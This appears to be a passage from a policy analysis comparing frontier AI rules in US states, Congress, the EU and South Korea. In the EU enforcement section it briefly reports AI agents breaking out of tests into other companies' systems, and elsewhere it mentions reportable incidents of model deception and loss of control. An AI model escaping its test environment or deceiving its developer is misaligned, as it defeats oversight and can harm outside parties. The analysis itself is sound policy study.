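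According to NYU Stern, New York passed a similar audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The press reports on Hochul's redline don't list an audit among the clauses she cut, so legislators may have dropped it earlier.

The companies' positions on the main state texts have shifted over time, and the firms have often disagreed with one another.

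| Text | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Anthropic and Elon Musk, cautiously | Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| New York's June 2025 bill | Labour groups, AI safety groups and some start-ups and investors | NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the American Innovators Network and Leading the Future |
| New York's alignment with SB 53 | OpenAI and other AI companies | The bill's sponsors, at first |
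| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Other technology lobbyists |
| Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |

Michigan's frontier bill was still pending in June 2026, so it has no outcome to compare. Massachusetts may provide a better test than Illinois, because its proposal goes beyond checking paperwork and divides the leading developers. If legislators there require frequent technical evaluations over the objections of OpenAI and Google, they will have shown that a state can add a demanding rule without the agreement of most large companies. If they give up because Massachusetts evaluators would duplicate the Illinois audits, that would be the first clear sign that the need to fit with other states' rules makes departure harder. Giving up because evaluations are too expensive would not be such a sign, since that objection would apply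 even if no other state had rules.

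## The US federal retreat of 2025 and the preemption bills of 2026

State legislators could choose whether to go beyond the shared design, but in 2025 and 2026 Congress considered several ways of taking that choice away from them. Before that, the federal government had dropped its own rule for frontier developers. That retreat is a useful test of the lock-in argument, because the country with the most leading developers abandoned a rule that other governments were copying.

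### Leaving early cost little

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of models above a compute threshold to report how they trained and protected their models, who held the weights, and how the models performed when testers tried to bring out dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from companies for national defence. The order didn't require companies to publish a safety framework or hold back a dangerous model, so it contained only part of the shared design.

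President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the compulsory reports. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to collect them every quarter but had not finalized it. The government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, CAISI. It tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and had never needed the order's compulsory powers.

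If the rule had been locked in, leaving it should have led to lost investment, delayed products or weaker cooperation with other regulators. It is hard to find any sign of these effects. But this is a weak test, because in January 2025 no American state had a frontier AI law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had not begun. In the coordination game, a government that leaves gives up *b* for every partner with the same rule, and Washington had almost no partners yet. The retreat therefore shows that a government can leave without losing much before others join, but we can infer little from it about what a government would lose by leaving in 2026.

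The rule was also easy to drop because it rested on an executive order, which a later president can revoke with a signature. Repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers of Congress.

The federal government lost a regular source of information about the most capable models. It would have lost this even if no other jurisdiction had regulated them, so the loss did not come from incompatibility with other jurisdictions' rules. Other governments also did not follow the federal retreat, since the three states kept the revoked order's threshold in the laws they passed later.

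### Attempts to displace the state laws

Looser federal policy gave developers little relief once states had their own rules, because a company that no longer reported to the federal government still had to produce a safety framework for California. To give developers more relief, the federal government also had to stop the states from regulating them.

Congress first attempted preemption in 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, when the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would not have replaced those laws with federal safety rules. Supporters later offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate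 removed it from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband programme funds that were left for purposes other than building networks.

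Despite these threats, New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws in the following months. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. If a state did lose broadband money, that would be a real cost of regulating AI, but the state would lose it because the federal government disapproved, not because its rules differed from other states'.

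On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

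The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so we can't use it as the missing value of *b* for frontier rules. The three state framework duties are so similar that replacing them with one federal duty would probably do little to speed up adoption.

### Washington asks for access again

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that restored some federal scrutiny of frontier models on a voluntary basis. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a framework for certain developers to share models with the government before public release, so officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. According to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model.

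In one respect this goes further than Biden's order, which required developers to share test results but not the model itself. But a company can decline the new request.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the Seoul commitments, it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

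The administration had reason to want this information regardless of what other governments did. So its partial return to the shared design is better evidence that it found scrutiny of frontier models useful than that the design had become too hard to leave.

### What the House bills took from the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) on 4 June with two more members from each party. Trahan called the draft an opening bid. On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925.

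Both texts take much of their content from the state laws, and the second takes more from the New York and Illinois laws than the first does.

| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in the states | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
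| Published framework | Ten subjects | Ten similar subjects | Nine subjects, plus federal minimum requirements |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | As in the states |
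| Outside checks | Yearly audit, in Illinois only | Licensed verifier every six months | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
| Disclosure statement | New York and Illinois | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | As in the June draft |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency orders |

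The FRONTIER Act's audit clause closely follows Illinois's, down to its rules on conflicts of interest, fees, note-taking and publication. Congress would be copying a duty that no company has yet carried out, because Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

The framework list also shows signs of copying. California asks developers how they reduce the risks their tests reveal. Neither House text has a separate item on this, but later items in both refer to "such mitigation", as if an earlier item had described it. The FRONTIER Act drops California's tenth subject, managing the risk from a company's own use of its models, although other clauses still cover internal use.

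The new coverage test would cover a different set of companies than the state laws do. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would owe the main federal duties but none of the large-developer duties in the states. One that sold $600 million of services a year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would owe the state duties but not the federal ones. A company with almost no sales would still be exempt from the main federal duties however much it spent.

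A federal bill that started with California's 15-day deadline later incorporated New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audit requirement. Even with the revised coverage test, these borrowings are evidence that later governments can improve the shared design. If Congress had frozen the states' rules after California's SB 53, neither provision would have been available to copy.

### Where the FRONTIER Act goes further

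The bill's definition of a critical safety incident would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, because it covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody has been hurt. The developer in the earlier example, which discovers a theft on the morning of 1 March 2027, would have to report it by 4 March. The breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The sponsors dropped the harm requirement in their June draft, a month before the breach, so the change wasn't a reaction to it.

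The bill also addresses the complaint that companies write their own standards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to small models if they became more dangerous.

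The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier as well as an auditor. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It could fail a company that keeps its promises if those promises are very weak, whereas an auditor in Illinois has to approve such a company.

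The bill's standard of adequacy is unusual because it weighs risk against benefit. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model could pass if its expected benefits were worth $1 billion. A very profitable model could therefore carry more risk than a less useful one. The bill doesn't specify how a verifier should value deaths.

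The Secretary of Commerce could also stop a company from training, releasing or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has two stages:

1. **Provisional order:** the Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem first. In an emergency, the Secretary can act without notice. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the company can ask for a hearing.
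2. **Final order:** the Secretary makes a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No American state has a comparable power. It lets officials refuse a release, which published frameworks don't, but it isn't licensing because a company doesn't need permission in advance. Congress could add this power without discarding anything the states require.

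### What section 9(b) would forbid

In return for these duties, Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

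The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. It might mean any duty that the federal act doesn't already contain, so California could keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that match the federal act. Or it might mean duties that states adopt after the federal act passes, which would not affect any of the three existing laws. The sponsors' summary counts against the second reading because it names those laws as targets.

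Several departures would clearly become illegal. Massachusetts couldn't require developers to hire evaluators every four months, because the clause covers any outside assessment of catastrophic risk. States also couldn't require a licence, because the definition of auditing and verification includes any requirement to get approval before developing or releasing a model.

It is less clear whether section 9(b) of the bill covers New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky releases. A court might conclude that it doesn't, because the ban isn't a disclosure, an audit or a report. But the bill's list of protected state powers lets states regulate AI use only if they impose no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. This suggests that the sponsors didn't want states to control releases.

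The clause could also displace state rules where no federal rule would replace them. Its incident reporting section refers to any AI model and any developer, while the federal duty applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations. For example, Section 9(b) would apparently bar Illinois from requiring the developer of a small but dangerous biological model to report the theft of its weights, even though federal law would not require the report either.

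States would keep their general consumer, civil rights and privacy laws, their rules to protect children, and control over their own AI purchases. Their attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal transparency and reporting rules, but state legislatures couldn't change those rules.

### Ceilings, floors and sunsets

A preemption clause can be a ceiling, which bars state rules stricter than the federal one, or a floor, which bars only weaker ones. Section 9(b) is a ceiling in its three areas. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would replace the ceiling with a floor, so more protective state laws would stay in force. She has not released the full text.

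| What a state might want | No federal law | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter addition, such as frequent evaluations | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A looser rule | Allowed | No relief, because federal duties still apply | No relief, for the same reason |
| Licensing | Allowed | Forbidden under section 9(b) | Probably allowed, on top of the federal duties |

In the coordination game at *b* = 1, a state that kept the common rule got 15 and one that made a compatible addition got 17. A floor still allows the addition, but a ceiling bans it. Under a ceiling, the state has to keep the common rule even if *b* falls to zero, because the law now stops it from leaving, rather than the loss of a benefit. If legislators kept the common rule for decades under a ceiling, we could not infer from this whether they saw any disadvantage in leaving it.

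A ceiling would also keep states from correcting mistakes themselves. Illinois, for example, couldn't try a better audit and let others learn from the results. The Under Secretary could strengthen the minimum requirements every year, but an official who disliked regulation could keep them weak, and the states would have no way to make up for it. After the reversal of January 2025, they have good reason to worry about this.

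The argument for a ceiling is strongest when the federal rule is better than anything the states have. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without a meaningful standard is just a moratorium. The FRONTIER Act goes beyond the states on most points, but a rule that is the strictest in 2026 may be out of date by 2028.

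A federal floor can save companies work without a ceiling on state rules. Illinois already lets developers comply with its law by meeting an equivalent federal standard that includes audits, and all three states can accept federal incident reports. A company could therefore use the same documents in most places and do extra work only where a state required more. The main benefit a ceiling would add for companies is not compatibility but protection from stricter requirements in the future.

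The June draft's preemption was broader but had a time limit. Section 121 would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on what happens after a model is deployed. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the three frontier laws most and warned that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. SB 53 regulates both, since its framework covers development and its model report is required when there is a new release. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

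The section would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Suppose a state would gain 2 units of benefit each year from a stricter rule. It would lose 6 units under a three-year ceiling, but under a permanent one it would keep losing 2 a year until Congress changed the law.

As the time limit nears, it also shifts the burden of getting a bill through Congress from the ceiling's opponents to its supporters, because the states regain their power if Congress does nothing. Trahan called this a "forcing function". She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, which Congress never had to seriously re-evaluate.

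The draft's section on verifiers would also have expired after three years, so if Congress had deadlocked, the federal checks would have ended just as the states became free to act again. A state that had prepared for this could have restored its own audits quickly. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. It is narrower than section 121, but where it applies, it would be harder to escape.

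### A different design in the Senate

Senate Majority Leader John Thune is negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays an account by the Reuters journalist Courtney Rozen, whose sources included two Senate aides. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so the details may change.

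The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company can satisfy SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. Under a duty of care, it could follow its framework and still break the law if the framework was careless. The duty would be more flexible because courts could raise the standard as good practice improved, but companies would be less sure what it required.

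The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power officials should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

Like section 9(b), the draft would override state AI laws. By September 2026, three states and the EU had similar framework duties, yet the leading Senate negotiators were still discussing a different basis for federal law. This is evidence against the idea that convergence among the states has narrowed what Congress can do.

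### After the midterm elections

Neither House bill has passed. Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO (the largest American federation of trade unions) and other groups criticised preemption in the June draft. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee since the day its sponsors introduced it.

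The elections of November 2026 weakened the case for a ceiling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides setting a floor, the bill would expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

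Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, is still unlikely to pass. It lapses when the old Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump could also veto a bill that sets a floor, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

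A ceiling now needs Democratic votes in both chambers, and a floor needs Republican votes in the Senate and probably the president's signature. If neither passes, states can still depart from the shared design. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, but many candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so they may regulate those before frontier AI.

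## Simplification of the EU AI Act and the duties on general-purpose models

While Congress debated whether to displace the state laws, the European Union loosened parts of its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and contains the first formal amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on frontier developers almost unchanged. Lock-in could explain the difference, because only the frontier duties had close counterparts in American law, but some other explanations fit better.

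### A short law and a long code

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk: providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

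The safety framework, the central document of the shared design, appears only in the Code. The EU could therefore drop or redesign it without amending the Act, as long as the Code still covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

A provider can sign the Code or show another way that it complies with the Act. Signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties, whereas following an official European technical standard can.

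Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

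Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories.

xAI accepted the chapter that resembles the American laws and rejected the two that don't. This might suggest that companies accept a duty more readily when they have it elsewhere, but no American state had a frontier AI law when xAI signed. It had joined the Seoul commitments, so it had already promised much of the same work voluntarily.

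### Who can change the European rules

| Part of the rules | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 of the Act | The basic duties | The European Parliament and the member states, by passing a new law |
| Technical provisions of the Act | The compute threshold, the criteria for designating smaller models and the contents of the documentation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months |
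| Code of Practice | Safety frameworks, risk tiers, outside evaluation and reporting deadlines | The AI Office organises a revision, and the Commission judges whether the result is adequate |
| Guidance | How to read the Code | The Commission |

Guidance can add a lot of detail to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). One of the Code's commitments requires a provider to decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to divide this work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Providers can start using the report's detailed checklist without any change to the Code or the Act.

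The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU can therefore improve its frontier rules more easily than California, New York or Illinois, where statute sets the framework's contents. If the Code stays the same for a decade, slow legislation is unlikely to be the reason.

### Pressure to loosen the Act

Businesses and some member states wanted the EU to delay the Act. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. About ten days later, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year delay. Mistral still signed the Code that summer.

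The American government objected to the Code itself. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that it had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The most powerful foreign government involved was therefore criticising the part of the European rules most similar to American state laws. If the EU had simply given in to foreign pressure, it would probably have weakened the duties on frontier models first.

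The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The Commission explains on its help desk for the Act that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems with putting the law into practice.

### What the Omnibus changed

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. These are systems whose use could seriously affect people's safety or rights, whatever the size of the underlying model. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally set.

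The legislators gave practical reasons for this. Technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply before the standards and guidance were ready, at a higher cost than expected.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Providers and business users of AI had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now they only have to take steps to support that understanding. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market also got four more months to mark the systems' output as artificial.

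The same law added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU thus both loosened and tightened its AI rules in one law, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it.

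The Omnibus did not change the duties, enforcement powers or fines for general-purpose models. Its one change to the Code's status was to remove the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU considered formal approval not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and, in particular, create no presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If anything, the change makes the Code easier to replace, because the Commission will have no formal approval to undo.

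The AI Office gained sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It can inspect company premises in the EU and, if a provider defies an order, impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The EU therefore strengthened its supervision of the large developers while giving other businesses more time to comply.

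### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and restrict the model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No American state can block a model in this way. The EU already has a stronger power than the shared design requires, but companies still use similar frameworks in the EU and the United States.

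The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum would be 15 percent of its annual turnover. The state laws are much lighter on companies of this size, exempting them from the large-developer duties. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

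The AI Office has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission then announced 38 more staff for the whole office, along with tools for whistleblowing and complaints (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*).

The first formal step was a round of information requests in late August. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the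 AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title may not matter much, because a provider can be fined for ignoring a request under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

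Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents they had had, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Commissioner Virkkunen complained that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

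She also confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). California had concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet its own reporting threshold. The same kind of event could therefore reach regulators in Brussels without triggering a report in Sacramento, though the difference in definitions does not appear to have harmed either government.

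However, the reports don't prove that European law required them. In July, Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. The Financial Express calls those briefings voluntary. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

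Constantin also cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. But in November Virkkunen said that opening investigations was a possible next step, so the office had probably not begun formal proceedings. It appears not to have fined any model developer by early December.

### Was the EU protecting a shared rule?

If lock-in explains the difference, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems because few other jurisdictions had similar ones, and its frontier duties were harder to loosen because developers benefited from having similar rules in Europe and America. The claim about other jurisdictions is only roughly true, since Colorado had enacted a law on high-risk AI in 2024, though the state later postponed it.

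The timing is a bigger problem. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, California was the only American state with a frontier AI law, so the EU had only one partner to diverge from, and that law's framework duty had not yet begun. New York signed its law the following month, and Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, two days before the EU adopted the final Omnibus.

It is also unclear how much a European pause would have reduced compatibility between jurisdictions. If the EU had suspended Article 55 for two years, a developer could have kept its Californian framework and stopped preparing the European additions. It would have had less work, and its documents would have remained valid in California. The pause would have weakened safety oversight in Europe regardless of what California did.

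Foreign rules aren't needed to explain why the EU didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties already applied, so a delay would have meant suspending them after companies had prepared. They also covered far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, and most leading developers had signed a code explaining how to comply. The Hugging Face breach can't be the reason, because OpenAI disclosed it only after legislators had adopted the text.

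Comparing four of the Act's duties helps to separate these explanations.

| Duty | Already applied? | Similar duty in the American frontier laws? | Who must comply | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems | No | No | Many kinds of business | Delayed them |
| Staff understanding of AI | Yes | No | All providers and business users of AI | Softened it |
| Copyright policy | Yes | No | Providers of general-purpose models | Left it alone |
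| Duties on models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | A few of those providers | Left them alone |

The copyright duty counts against the lock-in reading, because the EU kept it even though the American frontier laws have nothing like it. The EU loosened the rule on staff understanding after it had taken effect, so a duty already in force could still be changed. The number of businesses affected could explain all four rows, since the EU gave relief where many companies had to comply and kept the rules that applied only to model providers. The existence of a code could also explain them, since the code covers copyright as well as safety. Four duties are too few to tell which of these two reasons mattered more.

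The official texts don't support the lock-in reading either. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU explain the Omnibus in 47 numbered paragraphs, called recitals, and none of them gives alignment with foreign rules as a reason. The Commission's explanation on its help desk is about implementation problems. This is only weak evidence against that reading, because legislators usually explain what they change and don't need to justify the articles they leave alone.

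Records of the negotiations would be more useful. They include the staff working document that accompanied the proposal, the member states' negotiating papers, amendments in Parliament and the companies' submissions to the 2025 consultations. If officials considered delaying the model duties but decided against it because developers would then face different rules in Europe and California, that would be good evidence for lock-in. If their reason was that companies had already complied, or that so few were affected, it would count against lock-in. If nobody with a vote proposed a delay, the reason may simply be that most businesses were complaining about other things.

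The next review of the Code, due by about mid-2027, should be a better test of the lock-in argument, because all three state laws will be in force by then and the EU would diverge from more jurisdictions if it changed its rules. If the AI Office finds a better alternative to the safety framework but keeps the framework so that developers can use one document in both the EU and the US, that will be the first clear European example of lock-in.

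## Whether Asian AI laws follow the design

The European and American rules came partly from the same experts and companies, so Asian laws are a more independent test of how far the design has spread. None of the five main cases appears to have adopted all of it. South Korea has a compute threshold and safety duties for frontier developers, but it doesn't require them to publish a framework. China has binding rules of a different kind, along with voluntary frameworks that resemble the Western ones. Japan and India rely on guidance and existing laws, and Vietnam has a broad AI law.

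### South Korea's partial adoption

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, nine months before California enacted SB 53. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening the country's competitiveness, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

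Article 32 contains the frontier duties, which apply to AI systems whose training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. A company responsible for one must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure from President Biden's revoked order. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists two further conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. Korea has no revenue test, so its law could cover a developer with almost no sales. But a system above 10²⁶ is exempt from the duties if it fails either of the other conditions, which gives the ministry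 a good deal of discretion.

Article 32 doesn't require a company to publish anything. Korean officials may learn how a developer manages its risks, but the public would have to rely on documents that the developer published for California. The article also sets no deadline for reporting an accident to the ministry.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly one-fiftieth of California's. The ministry fines only companies that ignore an order to comply, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The ministry can also issue suspension orders, which could cost a large developer far more.

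### A duty that may cover no one

In January 2026, the Korean government said that no model in the country or abroad met the criteria. An official called the duty a precaution against more powerful future systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*. 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reports the stronger claim that no model in the world had reached the threshold.

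The government's claim that the law covered no models is hard to reconcile with the Epoch AI estimates that Park cites, which put Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶, both above the law's threshold of 10²⁶. These estimates are far from certain, since the GPT-4.5 figure is about six times Epoch's earlier one. The government could still be right if the largest models failed one of the law's other two conditions. No Korean model had reached 10²⁶, so the duties would in practice fall on foreign companies first.

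The ministry has also suspended most enforcement for at least a year, until January 2027 or later. During this grace period, it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Officials told reporters they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. This is fairly direct evidence that Korea pays attention to other governments' rules. Korea could therefore enforce its law more strictly if other governments enforce theirs, or leave it mostly unenforced if they don't.

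As long as the duty covers no one, developers save nothing from Korea's threshold matching California's. The compatibility benefit *b* is therefore zero for now, and Korea would lose none of it by repealing Article 32.

### Why Korea adopted it and who objected

Officials said they wanted to prevent serious harm if a highly advanced AI system escaped human control. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters that Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". According to Park, the duty follows the declarations of the first two AI safety summits and draws partly on California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed three months before Korea adopted the duty.

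Park, a law professor on the presidential council on AI strategy, criticises the Act. He thinks the ministry wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to AI, and that it needed support from citizens' groups and progressive lawmakers. He also notes that Korea had no equivalent of the EU's single market to harmonise with. On his account, imitation and domestic politics explain the law better than any savings for companies.

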